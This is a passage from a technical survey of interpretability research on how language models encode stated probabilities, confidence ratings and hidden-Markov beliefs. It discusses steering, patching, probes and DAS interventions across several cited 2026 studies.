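The researchers also paired records with summaries that had led to written estimates within two points of each other, then added the same new tosses to both. When Qwen3-8B had read a record, its estimate was 12 points higher after 12 heads in 16 new tosses than after 4 heads. The difference was 26 points when it had read a summary. An ideal observer's estimate would differ by about 10 points in both cases. The size of this difference varied between records and summaries in five of the six models the researchers ran on their own computers.

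These differences almost disappeared when models reasoned in writing before they answered. In the three models tested this way, both records and summaries of 64 tosses had weights between 58 and 67. The models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. If a model miscounted, its answer nearly always followed the wrong count. In Qwen3.8-27B, the answer followed the written count in 179 of the 183 cases where the true and written counts implied different answers.

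Some of the newest commercial models come close to 64 without visible reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave records and summaries weights between 58 and 64. GPT-6 Sol gave records 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. Outsiders can't inspect these models' hidden states, so it is unclear whether they keep a count internally.

The researchers suggest that the open models reread the prompt each time they need an answer, rather than storing the amount of evidence behind a belief. They tested this in Llama by preventing all positions after a record of 64 tosses from attending to the first 48. Those positions could still attend to the last 16 tosses, which the network had processed with the earlier ones visible. If the hidden states of those 16 tosses had held a running total, blocking the first 48 should have had little effect. Instead, the slope for the record fell to 34%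 of its original value, and the weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2 tosses.

### Installing an answer without its evidence

In the steering experiments, the researchers changed the model's belief without changing the text. They took the average difference between hidden states for records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it once at the end of a 16-toss record. In Llama, this shifted the next-outcome probability by about as much as the real difference between such records. After 16 more tosses, at most 12% of the shift from steering remained, compared with 42% of the difference between real records. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were at most 24% and 43%.

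Both models kept the full shift when an equally long passage about a library replaced the sixteen new tosses. The tosses therefore undid the installed answer because they were evidence about the coin, not because they added distance. This fits the rereading explanation, since the record in the prompt had never changed.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. After 16 new tosses, it kept 34–61% of the installed shift, while 29% of the difference between real records remained. The change may have lasted because three quarters of the model's layers carry information forward in a running state and don't attend to earlier positions. But the model is also newer than the other two, so the architecture may not be the cause.

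Transplants worked less well than steering. The researchers copied the hidden states at the last one or four positions of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record, across several middle layers. Llama's next-outcome probability moved by at most 5% of the difference between the two records' probabilities, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Qwen3.8-27B, copying four positions moved it by 10–14%, but the record's weight didn't change. The 8-toss record counted as about two tosses with or without the transplant, compared with 21 for the 64-toss record.

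In Llama, adding a direction at four positions moved the answer by the full amount, but copying a real record's hidden states into four such positions barely moved it. The two tests used different records and layers, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, adding a direction may change the answer even at positions where the network doesn't normally store the relevant information. A record's information seems to be spread over many tokens, so running DAS at a single position could miss it. A stated "70%" is a better target because all of its information enters the network at one or two tokens.

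### What a successful swap leaves untested

DAS might find a subspace at the token "30" in a prompt about a coin, where swapping in the content from a 70% prompt raises the next-token probability of heads from 30% to 70%. This would show that the subspace can control the model's prediction for the next toss on that prompt, but not that the model now treats the coin as a 70% coin in other ways.

The written estimate might stay at 30%. Similarly, steering Llama shifted its next-outcome probability but changed its written estimate by less than one percentage point. A subspace that controls only the next outcome would still help explain a sampling error, but it would not be the model's general representation of the coin's bias.

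A second check is to add the same new tosses to an ordinary 70% prompt and to a 30% prompt where the model's belief has been swapped to 70%. When a prompt states the exact chance of heads, further tosses shouldn't change the model's estimate, so both runs should stay at 70%. If the edited run drifts back towards 30%, the swap has changed the answer without replacing the information behind it. This could easily happen with a swap at one layer, because attention at later positions can still retrieve the original number from the layers below.

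Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed a broader version of this check in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They compare hidden states by the answers those states lead to under many later requests, chosen only after the states have formed. In tasks about relations, programs and proofs, one compact code shared by all requests described two models' behaviour better than a separate code for each request. If the same is true of stated probabilities, one subspace could control both the next outcome and the written estimate. The coin experiments make this less likely for small models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the two answers draw on different parts of the prompt.

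## Confidence scores: where they form and how many dimensions carry them

A model's confidence in its own answer differs from a probability stated in the prompt. If a model answers a trivia question and then reports that it is 70% sure, that number isn't in the prompt, so it must come from inside the network. Confidence is still relevant here because researchers have traced it from the token where it forms to the token where the model writes it down, which the coin and marble studies did not do for a stated probability.

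### From the answer to the rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The prompt ended with "Confidence:". Each rating starts with a different token, so the logits at the final colon show which one the model will choose.

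The network could compute the rating at the final colon by attending to the question and the answer. Or it could form an estimate as soon as it has read the answer, store it at a nearby token and retrieve it when it has to give a rating. The line break right after the answer can distinguish these explanations. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, and the request for a rating comes after the line break, so the hidden state there can't depend on that request. If confidence at the line break affects the rating, the network must have formed it before reading the request.

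Kumaran and colleagues first tested steering. They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and for 25 that it had rated "No chance", and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at an earlier colon in the instructions, so the ratings don't respond to just any disturbance of that size.

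The second test was patching, which restores part of a damaged run. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other prompts, and the rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. If the damage lowered a rating from 85% to 5%, a 24.3% recovery would bring it back to about 24%. The line break therefore contains enough information to rebuild part of the rating without the answer. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected for the state that directly produces the output.

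Mean ablation tests whether the ratings depend on the information at the line break. It leaves the answer intact but replaces the hidden state at the line break with an average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident answers. This disrupted some of the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, while the same replacement at the next token had no effect. Because the disruption was only partial, other positions or layers probably carry some of the information too.

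In the fourth test, an interchange intervention, Kumaran and colleagues copied the whole hidden state at the line break from one question to another of similar length. Inserting a hidden state from another question might in itself disrupt the rating, so they compared donors with high and low confidence on the same recipients. Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both changes were larger than those from donors with the same confidence as the recipient.

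The comparison rules out general disruption, but it can't distinguish confidence from the features used to compute it. For example, the state at the line break might hold how well known the subject of the question is, and later layers might compute confidence from that. Copying the state from a question about an obscure subject would then also lower the rating. Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the line break holds confidence, and not merely features of the answer that correlate with it, is therefore slightly too strong.

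### The route between the two tokens

To find out how the information travels, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 consecutive layers at a time. They used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows the approximate share of ratings that changed.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | 10% | – |
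| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | 10% | – |
| Final colon reading the line break | 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | 20% | 22–28 |

Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model doesn't seem to compute confidence at the colon directly from those tokens. The other two rows fit a two-step route in which information from the answer moves to the line break, then to the final colon several layers later.

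The information also travels by other routes. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the final colon, and blocking the direct connection between them had no effect. Blocking every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of the ratings, so the information probably passes through tokens in the instructions. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When only the line break could, 40% changed, which leaves much of the effect unexplained.

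A model's confidence rating could come from the probability it gave its answer while writing it. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of the answer tokens in six ways, including their mean and minimum. Together, the six explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening at the colon just before the answer, where the network chooses the first answer token, didn't change the ratings. A model's rating is therefore not just a readout of its next-token probabilities. A probe could also read confidence at the token after the line break, but interventions there had no effect, so this is another case of information that is present but unused.

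Interventions can mislead if they create hidden states that never occur in normal runs. Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within the normal range, but the stronger steering went slightly outside it. Its cosine similarity to the original state at the line break was 0.992 to 0.994, while 95% of pairs of normal states at that position had a similarity of at least 0.998. Equally strong steering at the next token had no effect, which is better evidence that abnormal states don't explain the result.

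The main results also held for a 0–100 scale, for maths and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before answering, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but mean ablation had no effect. Probes could also decode confidence from much of the written reasoning, so the model may not have depended on the line break. In all these experiments, the answer was already in the prompt and followed different text than when the model first generated it. The experiments therefore show that confidence forms when the model processes an existing answer, but only suggest that it also forms while the model generates one.

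The obvious places to search for a stated probability are the number itself and the last position. These results suggest also searching the punctuation or line break after the sentence that states it, where the network may collect information before it reaches the request for a draw.

### Reading accuracy and steering the report

A model can have a usable estimate of its accuracy and still report the wrong confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked separately for estimated accuracy and reported confidence in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One prompt asked only for an answer, and a linear probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model would answer that question correctly in 50 attempts. Another prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and a second probe predicted the rating.

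In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between their weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were almost perpendicular.

To control the stated confidence, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from prompts that encouraged caution or boldness to different degrees. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over all questions. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its topic and difficulty out of the vector. On maths problems, the vector moved Mistral's mean rating from 64.7% to as low as 23.1% and as high as 99.0%. The largest changes came from vectors 75% as long as a typical hidden state, while the main experiments on Gemma used vectors at most 15% as long.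 Miao and Ungar report no comparison with random vectors of the larger size, so some of the change could come from adding any vector that long.

Their correction uses the probe to predict the model's accuracy on a question, then uses a calibration curve to find the steering vector strength that produces a matching confidence rating on average. For example, Mistral's mean rating was 51.4% at a strength of −0.50 and 23.1% at −0.75, so if the probe predicts an accuracy of 40%, the right strength is about −0.60.

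They measured the result with the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If half of the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 50% accuracy, the error is 15 percentage points. On maths problems, the correction lowered the error from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. These figures use the mean of 50 steered ratings per question, so a single rating would be less reliable.

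Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the right information but fail to express it in their confidence ratings. The correction is weak evidence for this, because the experimenters supply the link between accuracy and confidence. Any good outside predictor of accuracy could set the steering strength equally well. The accuracy probe also uses activations from a run in which the model is about to answer the question, while the rating comes from another run, so information in the first may not be available in the second, as with the reported probability of a coin.

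The steering results show that the later layers can produce a wide range of ratings. Post-training had made Llama more confident, but a vector taken from the base version still worked in the post-trained version, where a strength of −0.50 lowered the mean rating from 87.8% to 39.2%.

### Do perpendicular directions mean separate mechanisms?

We would expect two unrelated directions to have a cosine near zero, but so do most pairs of directions. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B. A value below 0.04 shows that the two probes don't share a direction, but it isn't enough to show that the quantities are independent.

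Perpendicular probes can even give nearly the same readings. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the readings of two probes w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The cosine between two probes does not account for Σ, the covariance of the activations. If one probe reads only the first neuron and the other reads only the second, their cosine is zero, but their readings will have a correlation of 0.9 if the two neurons do.

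Miao and Ungar's further tests make this unlikely in their data. They extracted ten directions for each quantity and found that the angles between the two subspaces were close to those between random subspaces. The strongest correlation between the two subspaces' contents was at most 0.40 in any layer. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power. When they removed the stated-confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%.

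This still doesn't show that separate mechanisms produce them. Later layers can read a quantity along one direction and write a result along another. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers, for example, it represents the numbers along nearly perpendicular directions and then compares them, so both directions belong to the same mechanism. A direct test would change activations along the accuracy directions and check whether the stated confidence changes too, but Miao and Ungar steered only the stated confidence.

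Two of their other results suggest that the quantities do interact. When they computed the confidence and accuracy directions from differences between averages instead of probe weights, the cosine between the directions was as high as +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. Steering confidence when the second prompt was used also made the model's answers less accurate, although a large push might reduce accuracy anyway.

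Miao and Ungar call the change of sign "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to a conflict between solving a problem and assessing it. But they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first. Written reasoning therefore can't explain the change, though the request for a solution might. Whatever the cause, the angle depends on the prompt and the method used to find the directions, not just on the model.

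### The five-dimension bound

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used DAS to find out how many dimensions a model needs to represent whether an answer is correct. They use "confidence" for this internal information, not for a number that the model reports. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave the models a question with one of its answers and saved a single layer's hidden state at the last token.

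For each number of dimensions k, they trained a d × k matrix of directions and a classifier that labels answers as correct or incorrect. The training loss had three parts. The first rewarded correct labels, the second rewarded swaps between a correct and an incorrect answer that flipped the classifier's label, and the third kept the directions close to perpendicular. Each training batch had 64 pairs. None of the test questions appeared in training.

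The table shows how well the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
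| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.894 |

Every model scored best with between one and five dimensions. Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in the five models and the layers they tested. But using one dimension never scored more than 0.011 below the best. They ran DAS with a single random seed and give no error margins for its scores. In a similar sweep with a purely statistical method, the scores for GPT-2 typically varied by about 0.02 between test groups. The differences are therefore too small to show that five dimensions work better than one.

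A more serious problem is that Cho and colleagues never ran the network after the swap. They applied DAS to saved hidden states, and the swap had to change the classifier's label rather than the model's own answer. In the searches by Geiger and colleagues and by Muratore and Mathis, the changed state passed through the network's remaining layers. Without this step, the result shows what a classifier can use, which may differ from what the model uses.

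If the classifier is linear, as the study's ordinary probes are, a small number of dimensions is almost guaranteed. Its score is w · h + b, which depends on the hidden state only through the direction w. Swapping the content of that one direction gives

w · h' = w · h_source,

so the base always receives the source's score and label. One dimension would be enough however many the network itself used. Cho and colleagues make a similar point about erasure, another of their methods. Removing a single direction can stop a linear classifier from working, so its success can't show whether the network uses one dimension or eight.

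The steering experiment changed what the models wrote. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, pushing the hidden states towards "incorrect" raised the share of wrong answers on 617 new questions from 56% to 61%, and pushing them towards "correct" lowered it to 52%. Random and perpendicular directions had almost no effect. Five other models showed total changes of 3 to 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that the direction affects the answers, but the experiment involved only one correctness direction, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the number of dimensions.

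The direction also depends on the dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. A new probe for Qwen2-7B scored 0.98 on a fourth set, HaluEval, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction. Training on several datasets at once restored the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, so a subspace that covers many kinds of questions might need more dimensions than one for TruthfulQA alone.

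These scores are also for answers that the researchers supplied. On multiple-choice questions, a detector for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on the model's own. Correctness is also a yes/no label, while a stated probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so even a firm bound of five dimensions for correctness would be little evidence of how many dimensions carry a stated probability.

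### How late layers sharpen or flatten an answer

The final layers can change how confident a model is in its answer without changing which answer is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how some neurons in the last layer do this. Earlier researchers had found these neurons in GPT-2 and called them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Stolfo and colleagues also found them in Llama 2 7B and several other models.

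These neurons have large weights, but write almost entirely to directions that have hardly any effect on the logits. They act through the rescaling step just before the logits, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. A larger hidden state means a larger divisor, so all the logit gaps shrink. If a neuron adds a vector n that is perpendicular to the hidden state h and has no direct effect on the logits, the new gap is approximately

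new gap = old gap × |h| / √(|h|² + |n|²).

If n is as long as h, the gap shrinks by a factor of √2. GPT-4o's gap of 5.8 on the marbles would become 4.1, and the probability of red would fall only from 99.7% to 98.4%. Reducing a gap of 14 to the 0.85 that a 70/30 split requires would take a vector about 16 times as long as h. Like temperature, this can't correct a gap with the wrong sign.

Entropy neurons can still have large effects. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model becomes very certain during the repeat because it can copy the earlier text. When they held one entropy neuron at its average level over the first 100 tokens, the entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been making the model less certain, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

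The study also found neurons that change each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training text. These neurons can directly change the gap between two outcomes' logits. Suppose "white" is ten times as common as "purple", and such a neuron adds half the logarithm of each word's frequency to that word's logit. The gap then moves by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, towards "white", regardless of the marble counts. This would be a competition failure in the last layer, though the study didn't test prompts with stated chances.

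Later work found similar adjustments before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) converted the hidden state after each layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on multiple-choice humanities questions rose from layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. Calibration error increased between layers 25 and 28, then decreased until layer 31, while accuracy barely changed. The model's confidence was therefore still changing after its answers had mostly stopped changing.

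The output weights fit the final hidden state, so this method may decode earlier ones inaccurately, which could explain some of the temporary overconfidence. But Joshi and colleagues also found that small changes along one direction in the residual stream improved calibration without lowering accuracy. They regard this as weak evidence for a calibration subspace spread over several layers.

Late adjustments of this kind could mislead a search for a stated probability. DAS might find a subspace that controls how certain the answer is but doesn't encode the probability of either outcome. Suppose the base prompt gives white a 30% chance, the source prompt gives it 90%, and the network is calibrated on both. If the subspace encodes the probability of white, the swap should raise that probability to 90%. If it controls only certainty, the logit gap should keep its sign but grow from −0.85 to −2.2,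 which lowers the probability of white to 10%. When both prompts favour white, the two explanations predict the same result, so the test needs pairs in which the two prompts favour different colours.

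## Hidden Markov models and Bayesian tasks: inferred probabilities with a known answer

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces one visible symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the current state from them. If we know the rules of the process, we can use Bayes's rule to calculate the correct probability of each state after every symbol, and from these the correct probabilities for the next symbol. An experimenter can therefore replace one belief with another inside a network and compare the output with an exact prediction. This isn't possible with trivia questions, because nobody can calculate what rating a model should give after an experimenter changes its confidence in an answer.

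The network has to infer these beliefs from a sequence rather than read stated probabilities, but the same kinds of test would work for both.

### Updating a belief about a hidden state

The Mess3 process has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with 90% probability and moves to each of the other two with 5% probability. It then produces the new state's own symbol with 85% probability and each of the other two symbols with 7.5% probability.

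Suppose an observer considers all three states equally likely, then sees an A. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each state by that state's chance of producing an A, then rescales the results to sum to 1. State 1, which mostly produces A, now has a probability of 85%. To predict the next symbol, the observer must also account for the chance that the state changes first. If a state has probability b now, its probability one step later is 0.9b + 0.05(1 − b), so the probability of state 1 drops to 77.25%. The chance of another A is then 0.7725 × 0.85 + 0.2275 × 0.075, or 67.4%.

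Suppose the next symbol is a B instead. Just before it, the three states have probabilities of 0.7725, 0.1138 and 0.1138. Multiplying these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new belief.

| Symbols so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
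| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 67.4% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% | 34.8% | 50.4% | 14.8% |

If a network has read "A, B" and we replace its belief with the one it should have after "A" alone, its probability for A as the next symbol should rise from 34.8% to 67.4%. A rise to 90% would be an error of 22.6 percentage points, even though A would be the most likely next symbol at either probability.

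### Reading a belief from the hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the network's 64-dimensional final hidden states. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two dimensions are enough to represent it. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and projecting the hidden states onto a plane closely reproduced this fractal.

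This plane may hold the next-symbol probabilities rather than the belief. In Mess3, each determines the other, since if a state has probability b, its symbol comes next with probability 0.114 + 0.659b. To separate the two, Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a process in which different beliefs can imply the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between its hidden states matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (0.31). The hidden states therefore contained information needed only to predict symbols after the next one, although the regression recovered it only from all layers together. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs.

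A regression can recover beliefs even from an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on a process with four states and six symbols, and compared them with otherwise identical untrained networks. When the symbols were good evidence of the state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded and correct beliefs was 0.029 for the trained networks and 0.032 for the untrained ones. With weaker evidence, it was 0.025 for both. This is probably because an untrained network's hidden states still carry the recent symbols, which largely determine the belief. A linear formula that used only the last four symbols did at least as well.

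Interventions are a stricter test. X grouped the trained networks' hidden states into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state of the process, and replaced the hidden state at one position with a cluster's average. When the symbols gave good evidence about the state, using the matching cluster's average lowered the divergence between the network's predictions and that state's exact symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong cluster's average raised it to 0.938. When the symbols barely distinguished the states, the matching and wrong averages gave nearly the same divergence (0.0223 and 0.0228), even though a regression could still decode most of the variation in the belief.

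### Why an accurate probe can fail to steer

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports an extreme case in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. An ordinary regression probe decoded the belief almost perfectly, but changing the hidden state along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output.

They explain this by looking at how regression sets the probe's weights. Take the principal components of the hidden states, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. The weight on each direction is

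w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the target and the state's component along that direction, σ² is the variance along that direction, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which penalises large weights.

Without the penalty, a direction along which the states hardly vary can get a very large weight. The table gives a made-up example in which the target has variance 1.

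| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight at λ/n = 0 | Weight at λ/n = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0008 |

To raise the probe's reading by 1, an experimenter adds w/|w|² to the hidden state. With the ordinary weights, this moves the state by 0.0025 along the direction the network uses and by 0.1 along the direction it ignores. With the ridge weights, the state moves by about 5.2 along the direction the network uses. Most of the ordinary probe's weight is on the ignored direction, so a small movement along it changes the reading without changing the output.

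In the Mess3 network, a single direction accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. The standard deviation along it was about one billionth, which may be little more than rounding error.

Emneby and colleagues used DAS as a causal reference because it learns directions from the effects of swaps, not from how well the directions predict the target. They also fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different penalties and kept the one that steered best. The table compares the three methods on Mess3 and on a test with birth years in Llama-2-7B. Both errors are mean squared errors, and the last column gives the angle from the DAS directions.

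| Network and method | Error when reading | Error after intervention | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | – |
| Llama, ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | – |

In both networks, the probe that read most accurately was the worst at steering. Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama, where the ordinary probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. On Mess3, however, the ordinary probe read new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe but still couldn't steer the network. Accurate predictions on new data therefore don't guarantee that the network uses a probe's direction.

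DAS is trained to minimize intervention error, so its low error is expected. Its agreement with the ridge probes is more informative, because the probes were trained only to predict the target. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so an angle of 26° is close agreement. But Emneby and colleagues needed interventions to choose the ridge penalty, and the probes steered the model less well when the penalty was too large.

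They also tested whether directions with no effect on their own might work in combination, by restricting DAS to the 100 components with the largest ordinary weights in Llama. DAS found no direction that changed the output.

The Mess3 result is weaker evidence about internal beliefs than the Llama result, because the interventions took place at the rescaling step just before the logits. A direction that steers the output there might simply set the next-symbol probabilities.

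### DAS with a continuous target

The Llama test used prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, so the next digit gives the decade. DAS learned a single direction v at the last token of the name, after layer 8, and swapped the content along it.

The network gives a probability p(d) to each digit d from 0 to 9. After rescaling these ten probabilities to add up to 1, we can compute the expected decade,

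E[d] = Σ d · p(d).

DAS then minimises the squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's true decade:

L(v) = average of (E[d] − d_source)².

If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source in the 1980s, the expected decade should move from 2 to 8. If it reaches only 5, the loss is 9. The usual cross-entropy loss, which Mueller and colleagues use, compares the network's answer with a single correct one, so it doesn't account for the 1970s being closer to the 1980s than the 1910s are.

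The swap only partly succeeded. The root-mean-square error fell from 3.7 decades without an intervention to 2.5 with DAS. Some of the remaining error may come from Llama's own errors on birth years, because the target was the source's true birth year, not the year Llama would have given. Swapping the whole hidden state would help to separate those errors from errors caused by the DAS swap.

Different distributions can have the same expected value. Even odds between the 1910s and the 1990s give an expected decade digit of 5, as does certainty about the 1950s. With only two outcomes, the expected value determines the distribution. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the expected value is the probability of heads, so the loss compares two probabilities directly.

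For stated probabilities, though, squared error has a practical drawback. Suppose the network gives heads a probability p of 99.7% after a swap, and the target t is 70%. The slope of each loss with respect to the logit gap shows how strongly it pushes the gap towards the right value:

squared error: 2(p − t) · p(1 − p) = 0.0018

cross-entropy with a 70/30 target: p − t = 0.297.

The gradient from squared error is about 170 times smaller than the gradient from cross-entropy, because the probability barely changes with the logit gap near 100%. Miscalibrated models often start in this range, so cross-entropy with the full target distribution seems better for training. Squared error is still useful for reporting results.

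### Pretrained models on hidden Markov sequences

The Mess3 network was trained on only one process. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 ordinary language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models, with no extra training and no description of the process. In most cases, the models' next-symbol probabilities approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer.

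Dai and colleagues looked for the beliefs inside Qwen-3-1.7B using ridge probes restricted to the highest-variance directions, usually the top eight. This excludes the low-variance directions that made ordinary probes misleading in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They then paired sequences that implied different most likely states. At the last symbol, they swapped the whole hidden state, only its components along those directions, or only as much as was needed for the probe to output the new belief.

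They tested two processes. In one, the state lasts a long time but the symbols are unreliable, so a good prediction has to combine many of them. In the other, the latest symbol nearly identifies the state. All three swaps moved the predictions towards the new belief in both processes, except in layers 0 to 2 for the process with unreliable symbols. In those layers, the probe decoded the belief well, but even replacing the model's whole hidden state failed.

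A plausible explanation is that attention in later layers gathered the evidence again from the earlier symbols, which the swap had left unchanged. The coin transplants in Llama may have failed for the same reason. An early swap of a stated probability could also fail this way, even if the swapped state contained the probability.

The probes could also read predictions based only on the latest symbol. Swapping these had almost no effect when the symbols were unreliable, but worked well when one symbol was enough. Across both processes, swapping predictions based on a short window of recent symbols had the strongest effect of the candidates. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the correct inference from such a window. The comparison somewhat favours the window, since its "belief" is a set of scores for the next symbol, which we would expect to be closer to the output than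 the exact belief about the hidden state.

In OLMo-2-1B, a probe read the correct belief well, but all three swaps failed, including the full one. A full swap can change the output and still fail, because the score counts a swap as a success only if the result matches the prediction that the *correct* belief implies. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the hidden state at that position, so replacing all of it must produce the model's own prediction for the other sequence. OLMo predicts these sequences poorly, so its own prediction often doesn't match the correct one.

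This case resembles a model that misses a stated probability, because the information is readable but the output doesn't follow it. It could be a readout failure, in which OLMo computes the belief but doesn't use it correctly in its output. Or OLMo may never compute the belief, and the probe may reconstruct it from recent symbols, as it can in an untrained network. For a miscalibrated model, an experimenter should therefore compare the output after each swap with both the correct probability and the model's own output on the source prompt.

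### Training a model to use its beliefs

Training can change what information a model encodes, how the model uses that information, or both. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, separated these effects in a flight-booking task. A user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred.

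One version of Gemma-2-9B learned to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones. Another learned to recommend the flight the user actually preferred. In the last round, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the answer-trained model. Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately from the Bayes-trained one.

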